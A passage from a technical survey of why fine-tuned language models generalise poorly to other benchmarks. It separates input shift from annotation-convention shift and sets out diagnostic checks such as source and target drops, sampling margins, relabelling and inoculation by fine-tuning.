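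On AmbiQT, AIR has the higher F1 because it gives fewer wrong queries, with a precision of 75.8% against 59.0%, but IntentRL more often finds both accepted answers. AIR's lead in F1 is weak evidence about fine-tuning itself, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a far more capable model than Qwen3 4B. AIR also isn't entirely independent of Ambrosia, because its prompts include five worked examples from that benchmark.

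Yin and colleagues report that IntentRL always gives five queries, and that these produced more distinct results than necessary for 76% of Ambrosia's questions. Its set of answers was exactly right for only 89 of 440 questions by their count. This conflicts with Saparina and Lapata's own results for the model, which found the accepted answer to 88.7% of the unambiguous questions with an average precision of 74.7%. An extra answer cuts precision on a question to 50% or less, so the model can have given the right answer with extras to at most 28% of these questions. It must therefore have given only the right answer to at least 60.7% of the 309 unambiguous questions, or about 188. The two groups probably ran or scored the model differently.

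### Stating the rules in the prompt

Another approach is to tell the model which rules apply. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment suggests that this works only if the rules vary during training.

Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), in *GoLLIE*, had already applied the idea to marking names and events. They fine-tuned Code-Llama on several datasets whose rules conflict, such as ACE 2005 and CoNLL-2003. Each prompt contained a definition and a few examples for every label, taken from the dataset's own guidelines where these were public.

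The researchers also made it hard for the model to recognise a dataset and recall its rules. They shuffled the order of the labels, left some out, reworded the definitions and changed the examples. Sometimes they replaced a label's name with a placeholder such as "LABEL_1", so that only the definition showed what to mark.

The guidelines made no difference on the datasets used for training, where the 7-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 73.0% with them and 73.3% without them. This would be expected if the labelled examples already teach each dataset's rules. The guidelines helped on datasets the model hadn't trained on, where Sainz and colleagues report better results than earlier systems and found that detailed guidelines were essential. However, the test did use some information from the new datasets, because when a dataset's guidelines weren't public, experts wrote them after looking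 at some of its labelled examples.

Untrained models benefit less from definitions. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on five datasets of toxic or hateful text. Adding the dataset's own definition to the prompt raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. This 1.7-point gain is close to the 2.5 points that Šuppa and Kopčan gained by adding sentences about conventions.

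Prompts with added definitions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors that the models had made without them. The prompts must also have made many correct answers wrong, because otherwise accuracy would have risen by about 7 points. Errors made with high confidence were the hardest to correct, and the prompts fixed only 20.8% of them.

The models did respond to definitions, including wrong ones. When Casanova and colleagues gave them a narrow definition from another dataset, the models flagged too few texts, by up to 12 percentage points. Broad definitions made them flag too many, by up to 13 points. Their stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it didn't indicate when a definition was wrong for the dataset.

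One borrowed definition did slightly better than the correct ones, with an accuracy of 82.6%. This may be because annotators don't follow their written definitions exactly, so a model that applied a dataset's definition perfectly would lose points wherever the annotators departed from it.

The choice of base model also matters. Casanova and colleagues asked each model what makes content toxic and measured how closely its explanation matched each dataset's definition. Models with closer matches tended to be more accurate on that dataset, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences between datasets. Familiarity with the texts themselves didn't help. This supports the idea that base models have their own default rules, which sometimes happen to match a benchmark's.

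The models in this study include Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, which are old by late 2026. Newer models may follow definitions more closely.

### Training on explanations

Fine-tuning examples can also include a reason for each label. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. One version learned to give only the rating, and another to give the rating with an explanation. They trained both versions on each of six datasets and tested them on all six.

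For naturalness, the version trained with explanations had a lower error in 27 of the 30 combinations of a training dataset and a different test dataset, and its average error was 23% lower. The largest improvements came from training on film dialogue. The error on Amazon product questions, for example, fell from 0.0385 to 0.0162.

Even random words gave some of the benefit of real explanations. The researchers also trained on a mixture of the six datasets and replaced each explanation with random words drawn from the real ones. The average error was 0.018 with ratings alone, 0.016 with the random words and 0.013 with the real explanations. Shah and colleagues think having to produce extra text makes the model less likely to overfit, meaning to learn details of the training examples that don't apply elsewhere.

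These results concern only input shift. The same three language models rated the conversations in all six datasets using the same prompts, so the labelling rules never changed. If the rules had changed, explanations might have made the results worse by teaching the model the reasons behind one dataset's rules.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

The contrast between IntentRL and its supervised counterpart is part of a wider dispute. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on tasks whose rules they could change. One was the card game in which the player must reach 24. The model trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then took a test in which they were worth 11, 12 and 13. The other was finding a route through a city. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and took the test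 with directions such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule. Each task had one version in text and one with images. Scores under the new rules, in per cent:

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

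The card scores are the share of games won, and the navigation scores are the share of correct steps. Reinforcement learning raised scores on all four tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. But the gains in the card game were small, and the model still lost about 85% of its games under the new rule. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed some supervised fine-tuning beforehand to stabilize the model's output format.

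The collapse in navigation looks like the one in Sokoban, where the supervised model kept using the old names for its moves. Lin and colleagues designed their Sokoban experiment partly in response to results like this. When the names varied in training and the prompt stated them, the supervised fine-tuned model solved 84% to 92% of the puzzles with new names. So a model can fail to follow a new rule because the rule never changed in its training examples, and supervised training can avoid this failure.

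*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning usually generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, but proposes to narrow the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples. It also points to cases in which small models reasoned better after supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

By contrast, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, attribute the differences they found between the two methods to the training objective. They compared versions of Qwen3 trained on mathematics with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and tested separate skills such as calculating, listing every possible case and checking for errors. Supervised fine-tuning improved some skills but pushed others below the base model's level, while reinforcement learning kept them more even. The two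 methods changed a similar proportion of the model's parameters, so the amount of change doesn't obviously explain the difference. Neither method helped much on tasks that don't require reasoning.

None of these experiments tests what happens when two datasets give the same input different labels and the prompt doesn't say which rule applies. Reinforcement learning has no obvious advantage in that case, because its reward comes from the training set's labels. For example, if reinforcement learning and fine-tuning each produced a hate-speech detector that matched HateXplain's narrow labels perfectly, the two detectors would do equally badly under the broader definition.

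Even when the prompt states the rule, reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Piao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train SafeGuard-VL-RL, the image filter that did badly on Song and colleagues' test of changing policies.

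## Checks that reveal and locate the failure

When a fine-tuned model does badly on a second benchmark, an evaluator can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time: the model, the training data, the scoring, the labels or the stated rule. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work, starting with those that mostly need scores and ending with those that need new labels or more training.

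### Test the base model on both benchmarks

Fine-tuning may have helped even when the out-of-domain score is low, because the base model could have scored even lower. The evaluator should therefore test the base model on both benchmarks and calculate the share of the gain retained, which is the out-of-domain improvement over the base model divided by the in-domain improvement.

Saparina and Lapata give the scores needed to do this for Qwen3 4B, which they trained on Ambrosia and tested on AmbiQT. The shares in the last column are new calculations from those scores, not figures they report. Gains are in percentage points:

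| Training | Measure | Gain on Ambrosia | Gain on AmbiQT | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Full coverage | 58.8 − 3.8 = 55.0 | 9.1 − 9.3 = −0.2 | About 0% |
| Supervised | Recall | 68.5 − 22.5 = 46.0 | 32.9 − 20.5 = 12.4 | 27% |
| Supervised | Precision | 75.6 − 30.8 = 44.8 | 51.4 − 27.2 = 24.2 | 54% |
| IntentRL | Full coverage | 74.1 − 3.8 = 70.3 | 49.1 − 9.3 = 39.8 | 57% |
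| IntentRL | Recall | 82.4 − 22.5 = 59.9 | 66.9 − 20.5 = 46.4 | 77% |
| IntentRL | Precision | 77.5 − 30.8 = 46.7 | 58.2 − 27.2 = 31.0 | 66% |

The supervised model kept none, a quarter or half of its gain, depending on the measure. IntentRL, the version trained by reinforcement learning, kept more on all three measures. An evaluator who chooses the measure after seeing the results could make the supervised model look like a complete failure or a partial success.

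The share retained also depends on how well the prompt suits the base model. The base scores above come from a prompt that asked for readings and queries. With a prompt that asked only for queries, the base model's precision on Ambrosia's ambiguous questions was 48.1% instead of 30.8%. If that prompt had also raised its precision on AmbiQT by 17.3 points, fine-tuning would have added 27.5 points on Ambrosia and 6.9 on AmbiQT, and the share retained would be 25% instead of 54%. Nobody has reported the AmbiQT score with that prompt, so the 25% is only an illustration.

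A low share doesn't show what caused the failure. The share is also unreliable when the in-domain gain is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error.

### Allow for sampling error

Ambrosia's test set has only 131 ambiguous questions. For a score p on n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.588 and n = 131, the margin of error is 0.084, or about 8 percentage points either way. The supervised model's 58.8% could easily have been 51% or 67% on another set of similar questions. The true margin may be wider, because some questions share a database layout and so aren't fully independent.

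IntentRL's 15-point lead over the supervised model is larger than chance would normally produce, since the margin of error for the difference between two such scores is about 11 points. But IntentRL scored 74.1% when it wrote out its readings and 71.8% when it did not, a difference of only three questions.

AmbiQT's test set has 1,954 examples, so the margin of error on the supervised model's 9.1% is only 1.3 points, small enough to conclude that this model kept almost none of its full-coverage gain. IntentRL's share of 57% is less precise, with a range of roughly 49% to 64%, mainly because the Ambrosia test set is small.

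These margins account only for the choice of test questions. Retraining with a different random seed might produce a different model, as D'Amour and colleagues found with BERT, so an evaluator should repeat the training a few times if the budget allows.

### Train and test in both directions

A model may score lower on the target benchmark simply because the target is harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate this from a failure to transfer by also training a model on the target's own examples. They define two drops:

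source drop = source model's score on the source − source model's score on the target

target drop = target model's score on the target − source model's score on the target

Suppose a model scores 90 on its source and 75 on the target, a source drop of 15. If a model trained on the target scores 80 there, the target drop is only 5, and the other 10 points reflect a harder benchmark. If the target-trained model scores 70, the target drop is −5, meaning the source model outscored it. Conversely, a model that goes from 70 on a hard source to 85 on an easy target seems to transfer well, even if a target-trained model would have scored 90.

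Calderon and colleagues measured source and target drops for 21 models on seven tasks, covering more than 14,000 combinations of source and target. For fine-tuned models, the difference between the source and target in-domain scores explained at least 75% of the variation in source drops on five of the seven tasks. A large source drop therefore often indicates a harder target.

The average drop for RoBERTa-large was 0.3 points in question answering and 1.5 in natural language inference, but 23.9 in aspect-based sentiment analysis (finding the features that a review praises or criticises). Each of the first two tasks drew all its texts from a single dataset. The third combined several datasets, so differences in annotation conventions may have contributed to its larger drop. But laptops and restaurants also have very different features, and the study doesn't separate the two causes. On a subset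 of this third task, the best fine-tuned model scored 74.4% in-domain and 47.2% across domains, while a prompted GPT-3.5 scored 52.7% and 51.9%.

The Llama 3.1 8B models fine-tuned on AmbiQT and Ambrosia are an example of a real failure to transfer. From AmbiQT to Ambrosia, the source drop in full coverage was 62.8 points (63.2 − 0.4) and the target drop was 66.0 (66.4 − 0.4). In the other direction, the drops were 56.2 and 53.0, respectively. The Ambrosia scores come from two different test sets, but this hardly matters with drops this large. A difference in difficulty explains about 3 points at most.

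LingMess shows the opposite pattern on Phrase Detectives. Trained on OntoNotes, it had a source drop of 9.7 points (79.5 − 69.8) but a target drop of −33.0 (36.8 − 69.8). Such a result is a reason to suspect the target's training labels, which here came from players of a game.

Testing on several datasets helps locate the failure. If a model fails on only one of five targets, that target may have unusual labels or texts, whereas failure on all five suggests a problem with the training set. However, the target drop can't separate input shift from convention shift, because training on the target's examples teaches a model both the target's kind of text and its annotation rules.

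### Break the scores down

The evaluator should report scores by category, because an average can hide the pattern that would identify the cause. For ambiguous questions, the categories should be ambiguity type and number of accepted answers. A model that has learned to always give two answers will never fully cover a question that has three, and one that has never learned to detect an ambiguous "each" will fail on scope questions regardless of the number of answers. For coreference or names, the categories should be the types on which the two sets of guidelines differ.

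Single and full coverage can also show whether a model stops after one correct answer. On AmbiQT, the base Qwen3 4B found both accepted answers for 29% of the questions on which it found at least one (9.3 of 31.7). The figure was 16% after supervised fine-tuning (9.1 of 56.7) and 58% for IntentRL (49.1 of 84.7). The supervised model seems more likely than the base model to stop after one answer, but the comparison isn't exact because the questions on which the base model succeeded may have been easier.

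Smaller groups have larger margins of error. If vagueness questions make up a third of Ambrosia's test set, as they do of the whole benchmark, there are about 42 of them, and a score of 50% on those has a margin of about 15 points either way. Types can also differ in difficulty, so a low score on one type suggests a conflict of rules only if a model trained on the target does well on that type.

### Refit the threshold and the output format

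For a classifier that gives each text a score, the evaluator can set aside perhaps 100 labelled target examples, choose the threshold that works best on them, and test on the rest. A large improvement means that the model ranks the texts sensibly but its original threshold was too strict or too lenient for the target benchmark, a difference like that between Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes. If refitting the threshold barely helps, the model either can't recognise the content or follows a rule that differs from the target's in more than strictness. The base model's threshold should be refitted too, or the comparison will favour the fine-tuned model.

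Evaluators should also try more than one output format, and the scoring program should accept any answer whose meaning is clear. On Ambrosia's unambiguous questions, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 led Qwen3 4B by 52 points when prompted for both readings and queries, but by 11 points when prompted for queries alone. Most of the apparent difference in ability came from how well each model handled the longer format.

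No single format was best for everything, though. The larger model's full coverage on ambiguous questions was 18.3% when it wrote out readings and 8.4% when it didn't. Asking for readings evidently prompted it to look for more than one.

### Check how common each label is

A change in the mix of labels can distort F1 even if the model's behavior stays the same. An example comes from autoformalization, the translation of mathematical problems from ordinary language into a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check proofs. A translation can be valid Lean and still have the wrong meaning, as when "there is a number k" becomes "for every number k".

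In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to detect such mistranslations, using errors that Claude Sonnet 4 had inserted on purpose. On their own test set, the fine-tuned model, FormalRx-8B, had an F1 of 88.1%, compared with 83.3% for the base model. On ConsistencyCheck, a benchmark of naturally occurring mistranslations, FormalRx-8B scored 59.6% and the base model 56.5%. About 65% of the gain from fine-tuning (3.1 of 4.8 points) appears to have been retained.

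But about three quarters of the translations in the first test set are wrong, compared with about one third in ConsistencyCheck. A program that called every translation wrong would have an F1 of 86% on the first and 50% on the second. The base model's 83.3% on the first is therefore worse than rejecting everything.

The F1 scores can be adjusted for the mix of correct and incorrect translations. The published precision and recall imply that, on the first test set, FormalRx-8B wrongly rejected about 18% of the correct translations and the base model about 66%. With the same error rates and ConsistencyCheck's mix, their F1 scores would be about 76% and 55%, a gain of about 21 points from fine-tuning. The actual gain on ConsistencyCheck was 3.1 points, about 15% of that.

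The correction also shows that only FormalRx-8B got worse by more than the change in mix can explain. The base model scored 56.5% on ConsistencyCheck, close to the 55% expected from the change in mix alone, while FormalRx-8B scored 16 points below its expected 76%.

The mix affects rankings too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the older Claude Sonnet 4 on the FormalRx test set (88.0% against 86.9%), but its F1 on ConsistencyCheck was lower (64.0% against 73.5%), even though their accuracy there was almost the same (82.9% and 83.3%). The newer model rejected fewer translations, with a precision of 92.4% and a recall of 49.0%, and F1 penalises the low recall more heavily than accuracy does. On another benchmark, EPLA, the smallest FormalRx model had the highest F1, 54.1%, but its accuracy was 9 points below Claude Sonnet 4's.

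Wang and colleagues think these reversals probably reflect the benchmarks rather than the models' abilities. Besides the mix of labels, they point to inconsistent labelling criteria in ConsistencyCheck and known errors in the data behind EPLA. They didn't relabel either benchmark to test this, but the precision and recall figures support the explanation based on the mix of labels.

### Relabel part of the target

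To measure how much of a drop comes from the labelling rules, people have to label a random sample of the target's texts under the source's rules. The evaluator then scores the same model answers against both sets of labels to split the drop into input shift and convention shift.

Suppose a hate-speech model is 92% accurate on its source benchmark. Annotators relabel a sample of 400 posts from the target benchmark under the source's rules. The model agrees with the new labels on 352 posts (88%) and with the original labels on 280 (70%). Of the 22-point drop, 4 points come from the change in texts and 18 from the change in rules.

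Only posts whose two labels differ contribute to the 18-point difference. If there are 88 such posts, the model must have followed the source's rule on 80 and the target's on 8, which gives (80 − 8) / 400 = 18%. The margin of error is about 4 points either way, so a few hundred posts are enough to detect a large convention shift but not a small one.

The result depends on the accuracy of the new labels. To check that the annotators apply the source's rules as its original annotators did, the evaluator should mix some of the source's own examples into the texts they label. Liu and Ritter did this with news stories from 1996. Two groups of annotators also disagree on some texts even under identical rules, and this disagreement can look like convention shift. To estimate how often it occurs, the evaluator can have new annotators label part of the sample under the target's rules as well and compare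 their labels with the original ones.

Rechecking only the model's apparent errors saves money and shows how many are correct under the source's rules, but it misses the posts on which the model matched the target's label by breaking the source's rule. In the example above, the evaluator would find the 80 posts but not the 8. Relabelling with a language model also saves money, but that model has default rules of its own and needs the same check on the source's examples.

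If the source's rules don't cover the target's texts, as AmbiQT's rules don't cover Ambrosia's scope questions, someone would first have to extend the rules, and the result would depend on how they did it.

### Fine-tune on a few target examples

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out why a model fails on a challenge set, a dataset that researchers design to expose weaknesses. They continued the model's training on a small number of examples from the challenge set, then tested it again on both that set and the original one. They distinguish three outcomes:

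- The model now does well on both, which suggests that the original training data lacked variety.
- Neither score changes much, which suggests a weakness in the model itself.
- The score on the original dataset falls, which suggests that the two datasets conflict in some way, such as in their labels or artifacts.

They saw all three. The first five rows below are for ESIM, a natural language inference model from before BERT, trained on MultiNLI. The last row is for BiDAF, a model of similar age trained on SQuAD. The answer to each SQuAD question is a stretch of words in a passage.

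| Challenge set | What it changes | Effect on the challenge set | Original dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap | Score held |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap | Score held |
| Spelling errors | Misspells words | Little improvement | Score held |
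| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | Little improvement | Score held |
| Numerical reasoning | Uses new pairs about quantities | 100 examples closed the whole gap | Score fell |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Adds a misleading sentence to the end of the passage | 400 examples closed over 60% of the gap | Score fell |

The numerical result is suspicious, since a small model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules correctly label more than 80% of that challenge set. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labelled neutral. The model probably learned the challenge set's own artifacts, and this risk is the method's main weakness. The method is also uninformative when nearly all the examples have the same label, because the model can learn to give that label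 every time.

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested whether a model had learned an artifact of Adversarial SQuAD, where the misleading sentence always comes last. They fine-tuned a small ELECTRA model on 700 of the dataset's examples, then shuffled the sentences in each passage. F1 rose by 10.3 points on the original challenge set (from 71.0% to 81.3%) but by only 4.9 points on the shuffled one (from 69.1% to 73.9%). About half the gain may therefore have depended on the misleading sentence's position, although shuffling also makes a passage harder to follow.

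Choosing the 500 examples on which the model's answers varied most during training gave larger gains, of 12.4 and 7.0 points. But F1 on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions, fell from 49.8% to 46.9%, although Chen and Tanrikulu conclude that this method generalises well. Their accuracy figures also seem to cover all 1,787 challenge examples, including those used for training, which would inflate the gains.

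*Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024) tested another ELECTRA model by adding a misleading word, such as "nobody", to the start of the hypothesis. This cut accuracy on entailed pairs from 90.2% to 25.8%. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, half of them with such words, raised accuracy on the altered pairs to 90.1%, while accuracy on unaltered entailed pairs fell only slightly, to 88.9%. But the words added to the training and test examples came from the same search, so the model may have learned only to ignore those words.

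To check for a suspected convention shift, an evaluator can fine-tune the model on perhaps 100 examples from the second benchmark. If its score on that benchmark rises quickly while its score on the first falls, the annotation rules probably conflict. If both scores end up high, the rules may still conflict, because a model can learn two conventions and tell from the texts which one applies, as the Llama model trained on both AmbiQT and Ambrosia apparently did. As a control, the evaluator can fine-tune another copy on the same examples with shuffled labels. Any improvement in that copy must come from the output format or the frequency of each label.

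### Test for side effects of the repair

Fine-tuning on target examples can recreate the original problem by fitting the model too narrowly to the second benchmark. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) define specification overfitting as an improvement on one measured property that worsens the main task or another measured property. One safeguard they describe is cross-specification analysis, which means reporting at least two such properties, such as how well an inference model handles negation and shared words. Of the 74 papers they reviewed, 62 tried to improve a measured property, but only 48 studied the effect on other measures.

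*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) scores models on kinds of test they hadn't trained on. Fine-tuning only on tests of specific behaviours made models worse in general, but adding ordinary examples to the training reduced the damage. An evaluator who fine-tunes on a few target examples can similarly leave out one ambiguity type or label and check whether the model still improves on it.

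Saparina and Lapata checked whether training IntentRL on Ambrosia had harmed its other abilities. Accuracy went from 92.2% to 92.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 80.0% to 80.2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They don't report these scores for the supervised model, so it is unknown whether its narrower training harmed its other abilities.

### Change the stated rule

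The last check needs no further training. The evaluator gives the model the same inputs under two different written rules and sees whether its answers change where they should. With HateXplain, for example, switching from the narrow definition of hate to the broad one should change the model's answers only on posts labeled offensive.

A third prompt should state the original rule in different words. If the answers change as much under the rewording as under the new rule, the model is responding to the wording rather than the rule. It also helps to score the answers given under the new rule against both the old and new labels, as Lin and colleagues did with Sokoban. A model that still matches the old labels is still applying the rule it learned in training, while one that matches neither set has probably stopped following any consistent rule.

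The same test could help explain the results on Ambrosia. An evaluator could instruct a model trained on AmbiQT to also write a query that returns both columns when a word fits two. If full coverage on vague questions rose sharply, the model would have been omitting the third answer because of AmbiQT's convention. If it didn't, the model might be unable to recognise the ambiguity, or fine-tuning might have taught it to ignore such instructions. Running the base model with the same instruction in its prompt would help distinguish between these two explanations.

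Contrast sets test the opposite case, where the rule stays the same and the input changes. Verma and Agarwal describe them as test examples edited slightly by hand so that the correct label changes but most of the wording doesn't. Like Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises, contrast sets reveal whether a model relies on cues in the unchanged words. A model can pass this test and still fail when the stated rule changes, because it may understand the texts well but apply only the rule it was trained on.

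The table matches common patterns of results to their likely causes. Several causes can be present at once.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Large source drop, but small or negative target drop | The target is harder, or its training labels are poor |
| Score recovers when the scoring program accepts other formats | The model learned the source's output format |
| Score recovers after refitting the threshold | A different threshold, or a different mix of labels |
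| Full coverage is near zero only on questions with three accepted answers | The model learned to give a fixed number of answers |
| Losses fall mainly on types that the two sets of guidelines treat differently | Convention shift |
| The model matches new labels made under the source's rules, but not the target's labels | Convention shift |
| The model matches neither set of labels | Input shift, or reliance on the source's artifacts |
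| A model that sees only part of the input does well in-domain | Artifacts in the source, though the full model may not rely on them |
| Target scores vary widely between training runs | The source's examples don't settle how to treat the target's inputs |
| A few target examples raise the target score and lower the source score | Conflicting rules, or artifacts in the target |
| A few target examples raise the target score and the source score holds | Too little variety in the source, or two conventions that the model can tell apart |
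| Answers still match the old rule after the prompt states a new one | Fine-tuning taught the model to ignore the stated rule, if the base model followed it |
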